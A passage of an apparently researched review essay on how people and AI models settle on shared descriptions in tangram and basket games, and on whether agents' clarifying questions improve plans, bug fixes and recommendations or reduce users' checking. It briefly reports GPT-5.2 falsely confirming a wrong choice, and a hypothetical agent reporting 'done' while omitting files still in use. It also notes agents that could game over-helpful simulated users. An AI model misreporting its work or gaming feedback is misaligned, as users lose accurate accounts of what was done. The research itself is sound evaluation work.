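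Overlap figures from different studies are hard to compare because studies calculate overlap in different ways. Suppose a director says "dancer with one leg raised" in one round and "dancer" in the next. One method divides the number of words that appear in both descriptions by the number that appear in either, which gives 1/5, or 20%. Another takes the share of words in the new description that were already in the old one, which gives 100%. The first method produces a lower score when a pair shortens a description, even though shortening is a sign that the pact is working.

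### Why descriptions get shorter

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain the shortening with a mathematical model of the speaker. The speaker wants the listener to pick the right item but would also like to say as little as possible. In a slightly simplified form, the value of a description u for an item o is:

U(u) = (1 − w) × log P(o | u) − w × c(u)

P(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o after hearing the description u, c(u) is the length of the description, and w is how much weight the speaker gives to brevity. The speaker isn't sure what each word means to this listener, so they average the value over the possible meanings.

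In one of their simulations, the speaker wants the listener to pick one of two objects, say a square and not a circle. Two of the available words each seem to have a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener. The speaker can use one of them or both. If the listener takes the two words to mean different objects, the combination makes no sense and they have to guess.

| What the speaker says | Listener is sure it's the square | Listener is sure it's the circle | Listener has to guess |
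|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Both words | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The listener picks the square 55% of the time either way, since half of the guesses are right. But the logarithm in the formula penalises a listener who is sure of the wrong object much more than one who is unsure, so the speaker starts with both words as a hedge.

Each correct choice makes the speaker more confident about what the words mean to this listener. At the start, adding a second word lowers the chance of a confident mistake from 45% to 20%. Once the speaker is 95% sure of each word, it lowers that chance only from 5% to about 0.3%. The second word still takes the same effort, so the speaker drops it. Over 1,000 simulated games, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about 1. A user might similarly start with "the reports that a newer version has replaced" and shorten this to "the old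 reports" once the agent has archived the right files a few times.

Priming alone doesn't explain why descriptions get shorter, because partners who only imitated each other could just as well keep repeating the long description. Hawkins and colleagues point to a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener couldn't talk, as long as they were told that the listener was choosing correctly. Speakers who were told that the listener kept making mistakes continued to use long descriptions.

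The model also keeps what a word means to one partner separate from what it probably means to everybody. If several partners turn out to use a word in the same way, the speaker starts to expect this from strangers too, so a pact can grow into a convention. (Hawkins and colleagues call pacts "ad hoc conventions", and most of the papers on AI below also say "convention" when they mean a pact.)

On this account, a speaker needs a reason to be brief and a record of what has worked with this partner. It also helps if both partners start with similar expectations. In the simplest simulation, two players agreed on meanings without shared expectations, but they had only two objects and two words to match. An AI partner could have too little reason to be brief, an incomplete record of what has worked, or different expectations from the person's.

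### People and GPT-5 describing tangrams

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play a game with 10 tangrams. The 109 human players were students, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person. Partners took turns as director. The director sent one message, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. Each figure came up once per block, for five blocks.

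| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout |

The copies of GPT-5 at first understood each other no better than mixed pairs did, but by the second block their accuracy had reached 86%. They apparently learned which figure each description referred to and then kept repeating the descriptions almost in full.

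People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies, where the rest relied wholly or partly on shapes and their positions. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. They also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. A typical description went from "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts and triangles to just "leaping dancer". With these instructions, 59% of the people who played with GPT-5 thought their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original instructions.

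With the revised instructions, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those in human pairs. But accuracy was only slightly better than with the original instructions and still far below that of human pairs, and the small increase in overlap could have been due to chance. Two copies of GPT-5 with the revised instructions were brief, accurate and consistent. GPT-5 could therefore settle on short names with a copy of itself, but not reliably with a person.

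### When partners can talk freely

The matchers in these games couldn't ask questions or propose better names, as people in the original tangram experiment often did. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), partners could exchange as many typed messages as they liked. The director saw pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times without switching roles. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

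| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started slightly above that of human pairs and then fell by about 46 points in three rounds, mainly for two reasons. GPT-5.2 sometimes lost its place and described the wrong basket. It also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, so overlap dropped sharply in the third and fourth rounds.

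In the first two rounds, one matcher asked about the band below a basket's rim, including whether it had a zigzag pattern, and chose correctly both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2, the director, described a cat-shaped basket instead of the target. In the fourth, it described a basket the matcher had already used. When the matcher pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied "Got it" and said this basket was correct for the new position. A shared name can't help when the director describes the wrong item, so the collapse in accuracy is only partly a failure to agree on expressions.

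Some matchers asked GPT-5.2 questions at first and then seemed to give up. On a five-point scale, matchers with an AI director rated the improvement in their collaboration 2.1 on average, compared with 4.9 for those with a human director. If users of real agents give up too, misunderstandings will last longer because users will stop pointing them out.

When people described baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy didn't improve either, and these pairs exchanged the most words and messages. GPT-5.2 asked a confirmation question after many descriptions, whether or not they were unclear. One person described a rabbit-shaped basket that was easy to distinguish from the others, and GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet. The person used the phrase in later rounds and finally said "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed this as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet", bringing back a detail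 the person had dropped.

As the matcher, GPT-5.2 tended to repeat a whole description back where a person would type "got it". In games between two copies of the model, the players sometimes discussed a basket at length and appeared to clear up the confusion, but the matcher then placed the wrong basket.

### Why the studies disagree about pairs of models

Two copies of GPT-5 rose to 99% accuracy in one study, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% in the other. To investigate this difference, researchers from both teams ran 40 new games with the baskets, each between copies of the same model (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). Half of the games used a prompt like the one in the first basket study, which asked directors to be "concise but informative". The other half used direct instructions adapted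 from the second tangram experiment, such as to use "just 1-2 words" in later rounds.

| Model | Words per round, "concise but informative" | Words per round, direct orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | about 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | about 173 |

When given direct orders, GPT-5.5 used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the fifth. By then it was reusing all of its wording, and accuracy was 97.5%. When given the general principle, both models shortened their messages only modestly over the five rounds.

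Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that prompt style explains the conflicting results. Their explanation is convincing for length, although their two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the replies. But the original studies hardly disagreed about length. GPT-5 also stayed wordy in the tangram game until the researchers told it to be brief.

The real difference between the studies was in accuracy. The prompt doesn't explain it, because accuracy in the new games was high under both prompts. A likelier cause is that models in the first basket study saw the pictures for each round only once and afterwards had only the text. They could reread their old descriptions but couldn't check which baskets those referred to. The new games kept the earlier pictures, with right and wrong placements marked, as the tangram study had done. But the researchers also changed how the matcher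 saw its own board and didn't test these changes separately, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Reasoning may matter too. In the first basket study, a few extra games with reasoning turned on ended at 92–100% accuracy instead of 77%.

If memory is the cause, an agent that remembers the phrase "the old reports" but has no record of which files it moved would be in the same position as GPT-5.2 without its pictures.

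Copies of the same model don't always succeed together either. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell that paired copies of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a set of tangrams. Human pairs had improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds with the same figures, but the model pairs showed no comparable improvement.

### Word overlap without a shared history

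Two players may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because each would have used those words with anybody. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) separates these possibilities by constructing artificial pairs. It matches a round from one pair with a round from another pair that described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. Both players in an artificial pair had described the figure before, but never to each other. If the overlap in real pairs comes from an agreement between the players, it should disappear in the artificial pairs.

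The researchers used recordings of 42 human pairs and 45 games between copies of GPT-5. They counted how often a turn contained wording that both players used, leaving out common words and treating close variants as the same.

| Players | Turns with shared wording, real pairs | Turns with shared wording, artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 20% | close to none |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% |

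The people's overlap depended on their history together, while almost all of GPT-5's came from a style of description that every copy shared. A person would say "the batman", but GPT-5 wrote about a "lime-green three-pronged crown" on a low rectangle with a notch. High overlap, including the near-perfect overlap in some of the games above, therefore doesn't prove that partners formed a pact.

The people also became more efficient. They needed 3.9 turns per figure over the first 20 rounds but 2.6 over the whole session, while GPT-5 needed 2.0 throughout. Late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, and GPT-5 used about 90% as many.

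This is weaker evidence that GPT-5 never forms pacts. Its turns averaged about 59 words, against 7 for people, and two descriptions of the same figure at that length will almost always share some wording. Overlap was already 98% in the artificial pairs, so real pacts could hardly raise it further. A finer measure of how much shared wording appeared in each round did show a modest difference between GPT-5's real and artificial pairs. GPT-5 also had less opportunity to form pacts. Its games ended as soon as a director gave away the code that identified the target, so each figure came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

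A similar comparison could show whether an agent has learned a user's vocabulary. A tester could send the agent the same request about "old reports" twice, once with that user's history and once with another user's. If the agent picks the same files both times, the test gives no evidence that its history with the user affected how it understood the phrase.

### Three explanations for the trouble in mixed pairs

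One explanation is that models have no reason to be brief, because typing and reading don't tire them as they do people. In the formula from Hawkins and colleagues, a speaker who gives brevity no weight never has a reason to drop a word that might help. This explains well why the descriptions are long and why direct instructions shorten them. It doesn't explain the low accuracy of mixed pairs, which remained after GPT-5 had become as brief as a person.

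Another is that models don't keep track of what a particular partner knows. In the first tangram experiment, directors generally reused more of their wording after a success than after a failure, but success made no significant difference when GPT-5 described figures to a person.

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) found something similar in a card game modelled on Dixit. A storyteller gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the picture. Two of the players were given the same set of stories, so a clue that alluded to a story could work as a private signal. When GPT-5 knew that the other player had the stories, it alluded to them in 93% of its clues. When it had to work this out from the previous three rounds, it did so in 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still alluded to the stories in 83% of its clues without being told, but it showed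 awareness of the shared knowledge in its written reasoning in only 5% of cases.

So models can use common ground that somebody points out, but they rarely find it on their own. A user may do better to tell an agent "we agreed that 'old' means replaced by a newer version" than to expect it to pick this up from earlier requests. But poor tracking of common ground can't fully explain the tangram results, because mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs when GPT-5 was given the humanlike instructions and reused more of its wording after a success.

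Jones and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that people and models see the items differently. A figure that looks like a leaping dancer to GPT-5 may look like something else to a person. This would explain why two people succeeded together, as did two copies of GPT-5, but a person and GPT-5 did not. Pairs of different models also seem to struggle. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, first-round accuracy was only 25–33%, though they ran each combination at most twice.

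People identified 85% of the baskets from GPT-5.2's descriptions in the first round, which counts against this explanation, at least for long descriptions of real objects. Differences in perception probably matter more for abstract figures and short names. To test this, researchers could show newcomers the short names that copies of GPT-5 had settled on, along with names from human pairs, and compare how many figures they identified from each set.

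The descriptions are long because there is no pressure to be brief, and differences in perception probably explain much of the low accuracy with tangrams. Poor tracking of the partner may add to both problems, but it's harder to say how much.

### Training models to be brief and understood

If models are wordy because nothing rewards them for brevity, training should be able to change that. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model with 12 billion parameters in simulated games with four pictures:

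1. The model writes four descriptions of the same picture, taking into account the game so far.
2. A second model reads each description and picks a picture.
3. The shortest description that led to the right picture wins. Training makes the model more likely to write it than any description that was longer or led to the wrong picture.

This procedure only compares descriptions written at the same point in a game, and it doesn't require the model to reuse words or become briefer as the game goes on. Shorter descriptions presumably start to win these comparisons later on because the listener has seen the earlier descriptions, as the account by Hawkins and colleagues predicts.

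The trained model then described new pictures to human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by about 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition of a picture, people responded faster to this model than to versions without the combined training.

The researchers had to reward both success and brevity. A model trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer during a game. When they rewarded brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than chance with the photographs. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model rewarded according to where a listener would probably look while searching for the item. When training left out this estimate of the listener's effort, success was higher, at up to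 86%, but descriptions grew to as many as 24 words on average.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of human conversation instead of rewarding them for success. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and later referred to more briefly. Training then favoured the full version for the first mention and the short version for later ones. Without the preference for a full first mention, a model might learn only to be brief and use a short name before the listener could understand it.

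Researchers tested two small models as speakers in a word game, with GPT-4o-mini as the listener. The speaker might, for example, have to describe a dustpan without using the word or any part of it. Over six repetitions, one model's messages became 26% shorter and the other's 14% shorter, while accuracy improved. People's final descriptions were still much shorter, averaging 17 characters compared with 31 for the better model.

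The figure for humans excludes the 35.5% of players who kept changing their descriptions, perhaps because they had misread the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that some human speakers stayed wordy and kept introducing new words. So people strongly tend to form pacts, but not everyone does, even in games that encourage it.

In both studies' reference games, the trained model gave all the descriptions and the listener only chose, so the model never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed. The researchers also didn't replace the listener halfway through to see whether the model would return to longer descriptions for a newcomer. The results are good evidence that training can make a model briefer without making it harder to understand, but weaker evidence about whether a person and a model can work out an expression together.

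The tangram model also needed extra training because at first it couldn't write distinct descriptions of different figures. Vaduguru and colleagues trained its image-processing part on descriptions people had written, which may have brought its perception of the figures closer to people's. If so, the good results with human listeners are consistent with the idea that differences in perception cause much of the trouble.

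Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for efficient persuasion might keep a product recommendation short by leaving out something the buyer needs to know. An agent can make the same mistake by reporting "done, archived the old reports" without mentioning that two of the files were still in use.

### How far picture games apply to office and coding work

Unlike the baskets and tangrams in these games, most things in an office or a codebase have an agreed name that an agent can search for, such as a file path or function name. Partners have less to negotiate when they can use that name. The games are most relevant to phrases like "the usual folder" or "the messy script", which identify a particular thing only to people who share a history.

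"Old" covers a whole category of reports, while a name for one tangram only has to pick out that tangram again. Players who name tangrams therefore never face the problem behind "grue", which is how to extend a word to new cases. A pair could do perfectly at a picture game and still disagree about which of next month's reports are old.

Players in the games also get much better feedback, since they usually learn after every choice or round whether they were right. At work, weeks may pass before anyone notices that the agent archived the wrong file. Hawkins and colleagues point out that partners who get no evidence of each other's understanding have no basis for forming pacts, so real work may be harder than the games in this respect. But it is easier in another way, because a user can write down a definition that the agent will see next time.

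When a user gives an agent a task, the user is the director and the agent is the matcher. In the basket study, this arrangement took the most effort and didn't improve with practice. Zeng and colleagues note that models did better as matchers in an earlier, simpler game with four photographs, where they could often interpret descriptions as the wording got shorter. The roles are reversed when the agent reports back, and GPT-5.2 was at its worst when describing things to people.

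Hua and colleagues also tested their models on 481 replies from conversations in which an assistant answers questions about documents, on subjects such as social security and motor vehicles. A language model judged which reply referred more briefly to something already mentioned. One trained model beat its original version in 121 cases and lost in 45, with most of the rest tied. This suggests that the skill of referring to things briefly carries over from television scripts to conversations closer to ordinary work. However, the test covered single replies and measured only brevity, so it doesn't show whether users understood the replies.

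Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle that required both partners to act and to keep up with a changing situation. According to the summary by Zeng, Paige and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to clarify when its partner asked it to, and failed to update its assumptions after a correction. The partners' shared wording was limited and declined over the rounds. People were more likely to adopt GPT-4.1's expressions than it was to adopt theirs, as with the spreadsheet tool.

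Little research covers longer tasks, even between people. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026), which studies people who repeatedly assemble physical objects together, notes that few studies cover multi-step tasks that combine speech and gesture. The newest model in any of the games described here is GPT-5.5, and later models such as GPT-6 Astra may behave differently.

Many requests need little common ground. Poelitz and colleagues place tasks on a scale from one-off requests, where the user's words largely determine the result, to joint work in which the partners keep revising their goals and assumptions. An agent that converts a file to another format can do without pacts about what to call things, but one that helps reorganise a department's records over several months will need them.

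Even then, a short, stable expression can be ambiguous. In some of the less accurate basket games, copies of the same model settled on the label "dark round basket", which could describe more than one basket in the set.

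## Effects of clarification on results and on the user's judgement

The case for agents that ask clarifying questions rests on four premises:

1. The agent's questions draw out information that matters for the task.
2. The agent uses the answers to do better work.
3. The improvement is worth more to the user than the effort of answering.
4. The user can still judge the result after answering.

If all four are true, people are better off with an agent that asks when a request is unclear. Most studies measure only the agent's success at the task, often with a simulated user, so they leave out the user's effort and judgement.

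Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the old reports but leave the audit folder alone. The agent asks what "old" means, and the user replies "replaced by a newer version". The agent then lists 14 files for approval. Newer versions have replaced all 14, but two are in the audit folder. A user who feels the agent has understood may approve the list without noticing those two.

### Planning with missing facts

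Agents' questions often miss what matters, as they did in Ask2Decide, the set of planning tasks by Tang and colleagues. The researchers also measured how good the resulting plans were. Each agent could ask questions first, knowing that its first plan would count. A plan that couldn't work under the true conditions received a loss of 1. Any other plan received:

loss = min(1, (f − z) / |z|)

Here f is the plan's cost and z is the cost of the best possible plan. If the best delivery route costs 100 and the agent's route costs 110, the loss is 0.1. In a separate run, each agent planned with all the facts available.

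| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all the facts | Loss of first plan when it had to ask | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Most of the loss came from plans that couldn't work. These made up 58–98% of first plans when agents had to ask for information, but only 5–28% when they had all the facts. So missing information was a bigger problem than poor planning, although DeepSeek did badly on many of the larger tasks even with all the facts.

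The study had no condition in which agents couldn't ask questions, so it doesn't directly measure how much asking helped, but the easiest tasks give a good indication. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 3.3 questions per task and had a loss of 0.18. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none and had a loss of 0.89, although both models planned perfectly when they had all the facts. On 17 much larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol missed most of the facts that mattered and had a loss of 0.88, so its questions were useful mainly when there were few things to ask about.

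A plan that breaks one unstated rule gets the same loss as a plan that breaks five, so an agent may have learned most of what it needed and still get a loss of 1.

The last column shows the results when the simulated user could reject a plan and the agent could revise it. Three of the models ended up almost level, although GPT-6.1 Sol had started well ahead. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved a lot, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often what it is. Scoring only the final plan would therefore hide most of the difference between an agent that asks good questions and one that waits for corrections. That difference matters in practice if drivers have already set out on the first plan.

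### How simulated users differ from people

Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the user on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. They then ran the same agent with an ordinary simulated user, a language model whose prompt contained the hidden facts and the rules for answering. They also built a second simulated user that imitated the participants' habits, such as how often they gave a reason for rejecting a plan.

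| | People | Ordinary simulated user | Simulated user modelled on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that could work | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Final plans that were the best possible | 82% | 83% | 77% |

An agent can exploit a user who explains nearly every mistake. It can submit a poor plan, read the correction and try again, without working out what to ask. People would often tell it only that the plan was wrong.

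But first plans failed more often with the ordinary simulated user (48.5%) than with people (33%), perhaps because people gave slightly more facts per reply. Final plans were about equally good with all three kinds of user, although 22 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The contrast between 43% and 7% is strong evidence that simulated users talk differently from people, but much weaker evidence that benchmark scores based on them are badly wrong.

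The 43% may also be specific to this study. Participants weren't experts in scheduling or routing, so they worked from written notes and an automatic check of each plan. They were also told to answer only questions about particular objects, which may have discouraged them from volunteering a correction. The simulated user had the same instructions, so this doesn't explain the difference between participants and the simulated user.

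Simulated users can also differ from people in what satisfies them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared human and simulated judgements of whether an assistant's last answer was satisfactory. The two agreed in 72 of 89 cases (81%), but both accepted answers so often that they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected.

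The simulated user's personality can also change the results. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated users five decision-making styles. Across seven models, agents succeeded in an average of 70% of tasks with a hurried, impulsive user but only 57% with one who avoided giving details. For Llama-4, the figures were 68% and 42%. A benchmark with one cooperative user would not show this difference.

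Some researchers write stricter rules instead. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a study of training by information gain, answers only the one thing the agent asked, in under 20 words. But a rule that sounds realistic can still be wrong about people, and the 43% figure would have been hard to guess without running the sessions.

Benchmark designers can reduce these problems by checking simulated replies against real ones, using several kinds of user, and scoring the agent's work before any correction. It is harder to determine whether a more realistic simulated user would change which agent ranks first. Tang and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their study can't show this.

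### When answers improve the work

An agent can get a useful answer and then fail to use it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real bug reports from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by cutting code and error messages. Six coding models then tried to fix the bugs under three conditions: with the full report, with only the short one, or with the short one and an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

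All six models fixed significantly more bugs when they asked questions than when they had only the short report, up to 74% more. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate on full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. This is good evidence that answers can replace much of the missing information.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. The prompt required the models to ask questions, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any when they were optional. The shortened reports also left out more than vague reports usually do. The simulated user could name the files that needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got file locations for 9% of the bugs and fixed 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest.

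Qwen 3 Coder is the clearest case of a model that didn't use the information it received. After the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code anyway and found the same files again. It fixed 52% of the bugs for which it had file locations and 55% of the others. Asking questions didn't save Claude Sonnet 4 work either, as its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compare Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Haiku 3.5. The two obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers conclude that using answers well matters as much as getting them. But Haiku's weaker programming skill explains the gap at least as well, because the two models came about equally close to the results each achieved with full reports.

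*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* separates asking from acting in a version of Battleship where one player can either ask a partner about the hidden ships or take a shot. According to Tang and colleagues, more informative questions alone didn't make players more successful, because players also have to use the answers to choose good shots.

Questions made a smaller difference to bookings. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *MAC*, tested a system in which a supervisor agent passes requests to specialists in restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. When both the supervisor and the specialists could ask clarifying questions, average success over five runs rose from 53.7% to 58.4%. The abstract reports a larger rise, from 54.5% to 62.3%, because it uses the best of the five runs.

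Conversations also shortened from 6.5 turns to 4.9, because the agents collected details at the start, such as the size of the group. So questions can save the user effort when the agent would need the information anyway.

The kind of question also mattered. When the researchers removed the supervisor's instructions for handling vague and ambiguous requests, success fell to 52.2%, slightly below the system with no instructions to clarify. GPT-4o played the user and a language model judged success, so a test with people might give a different result. In about 1% of conversations, the agent kept asking the same question and the simulated user kept giving the same reply, which a real customer would be unlikely to tolerate.

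In one large set of tasks, asking made agents less successful. Bao and colleagues took tasks that models could usually solve and introduced faults into the instructions. They then compared agents that could ask with agents that couldn't. In tasks with operating systems and databases, asking helped with every kind of fault:

| Fault in the request | Average gain from asking (percentage points) |
|---|---|
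| Missing or wrong detail | 20 |
| Ambiguous or vague wording | 15 |
| Unclear goal | 9 |
| False assumption | 8 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 are doubtful, because its success rate without questions differs between two of the paper's tables. Asking about missing details raised its success rate by 24 points compared with one table's figure, but didn't raise it compared with the other's. The figures for the other six models are consistent, and leaving GPT-5.2 out barely changes the averages.

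In tasks that called outside services through an API, asking questions lowered success for every kind of fault, by 25 points on average for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues found two main reasons in the logs. Agents that could ask questions sometimes stopped writing their API calls in the required format. They also tended to treat a technical error as a sign of an unclear request, and gave up when they could have retried.

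Without questions, ambiguous wording lowered success in these API tasks by an average of only 13% relative to the original instructions, and three of the seven models did better with the ambiguous version. Asking could therefore help little, and it gave the models a new way to fail. Current models may keep to a format more reliably, but developers should still check that adding a question tool doesn't make an agent worse at the rest of its work.

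### What people think of being asked

Success rates don't measure whether users find the questions worth answering. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) asked people directly. They built a "wayfinding" assistant that asks about a person's health concern as the conversation goes on. In early interviews, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said that being asked questions was more like talking to a doctor.

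The next version put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers eventually put the questions in one column and the assistant's best current answer in another. The assistant asks up to three questions per turn, and a user who doesn't want to reply still gets an answer.

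In the main experiment, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both the wayfinding assistant and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. When comparing the two directly, they preferred the wayfinding assistant for how helpful it was, how relevant its questions were, how well it fitted its answers to their situation and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would use next time.

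These results suggest that people like relevant questions, but they don't show that the questions were worth the effort. If they clearly were, people would probably want the same assistant next time. The comparison of how relevant the questions were was also one-sided, because ordinary Gemini asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout. Nobody checked whether the health information was more accurate.

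Schaekermann and Sayres (2025) conclude in *Towards better health conversations*, Google's own summary of the research, that the assistant was more helpful without adding "undue friction". The neutral ratings for ease of use are consistent with this conclusion, but conversations about symptoms grew from 3.3 turns to 5.0. The extra turns could mean that people were more interested or had more work to do.

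An earlier pilot found less benefit. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted had eight people request 14 short documents, such as emails, from a system based on GPT-3.5. The system asked three questions about each request, then wrote one document using the answers and one using only the original request. About half of the participants preferred the version without the answers. The two versions had the same average quality score, and the version with answers scored only slightly higher for matching what people had wanted.

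Participants still reported little annoyance. They liked questions that made them think of something new, but saw no point in supplying their name or organisation, which they could fill in later. Some also liked ideas the system invented when it had less information. GPT-3.5 is now very old and the sample is tiny, so the study is mainly useful as a reminder that people can enjoy a question that doesn't improve the result.

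None of these studies shows how often people would abandon an assistant that asks too many questions. Participants had agreed to take part, and those in the main health experiment were told to spend at least three minutes with each assistant. The studies also don't measure any benefit from reusing an answer to a clarifying question, because no answers carried over to a later request.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a few easy questions take little effort. Ninety people answered two multiple-choice questions before each of three recommendations, and only 17% agreed that this took extra effort. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. The experiment is also the main reason to doubt that people judge results as carefully after answering such questions.

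### Less checking after answering

Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or planning a trip. Half answered the two questions first, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, each combining a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the buyer could install it themselves or have someone else do it.

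Each participant saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty answer might recommend a lock that the buyer could install themselves, as they had chosen, but that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the errors by checking each answer against them.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
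|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs kept | 57% | 66% | No |
| Errors named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
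| Errors people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

Trust in the assistant, the usefulness of its answers and the mental effort of evaluating them didn't differ significantly. So people seem to have felt that this particular task needed less checking, not that the assistant was more trustworthy in general.

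The difference in review time is probably smaller than the averages suggest, because a few very slow readers can raise an average a lot. The researchers estimated a 23% reduction using a statistical model that reduces the influence of such readers. People who had answered questions also knew some of the options already, so they may have read faster without reading less carefully.

Clarifying questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers, but there was no sign that people had more trouble telling the two apart. Those who answered questions accepted correct answers 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for those who got no questions. Fewer people named or noticed the errors after questions, but those differences could be due to chance.

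Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant had to guess the preferences of people it hadn't questioned, so they had more to object to. Across all answers, 19% of their evaluations included a request based on personal taste, compared with 11% for the people it had questioned. Someone who rejected a faulty answer because they disliked the suggested hotel lowered the 39% figure, even if they never noticed the error.

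The answers of people who did get questions are stronger evidence of a loss of scrutiny. For them, one error was in a decision the assistant had asked about ("near") and the other in one it hadn't ("far").

| After two questions | Error near a question | Error far from the questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 60% | 43% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs kept | 72% | 59% | Yes |
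| Errors named in a request for changes | 23% | 37% | Yes |
| Errors people later said they had noticed | 37% | 43% | No |

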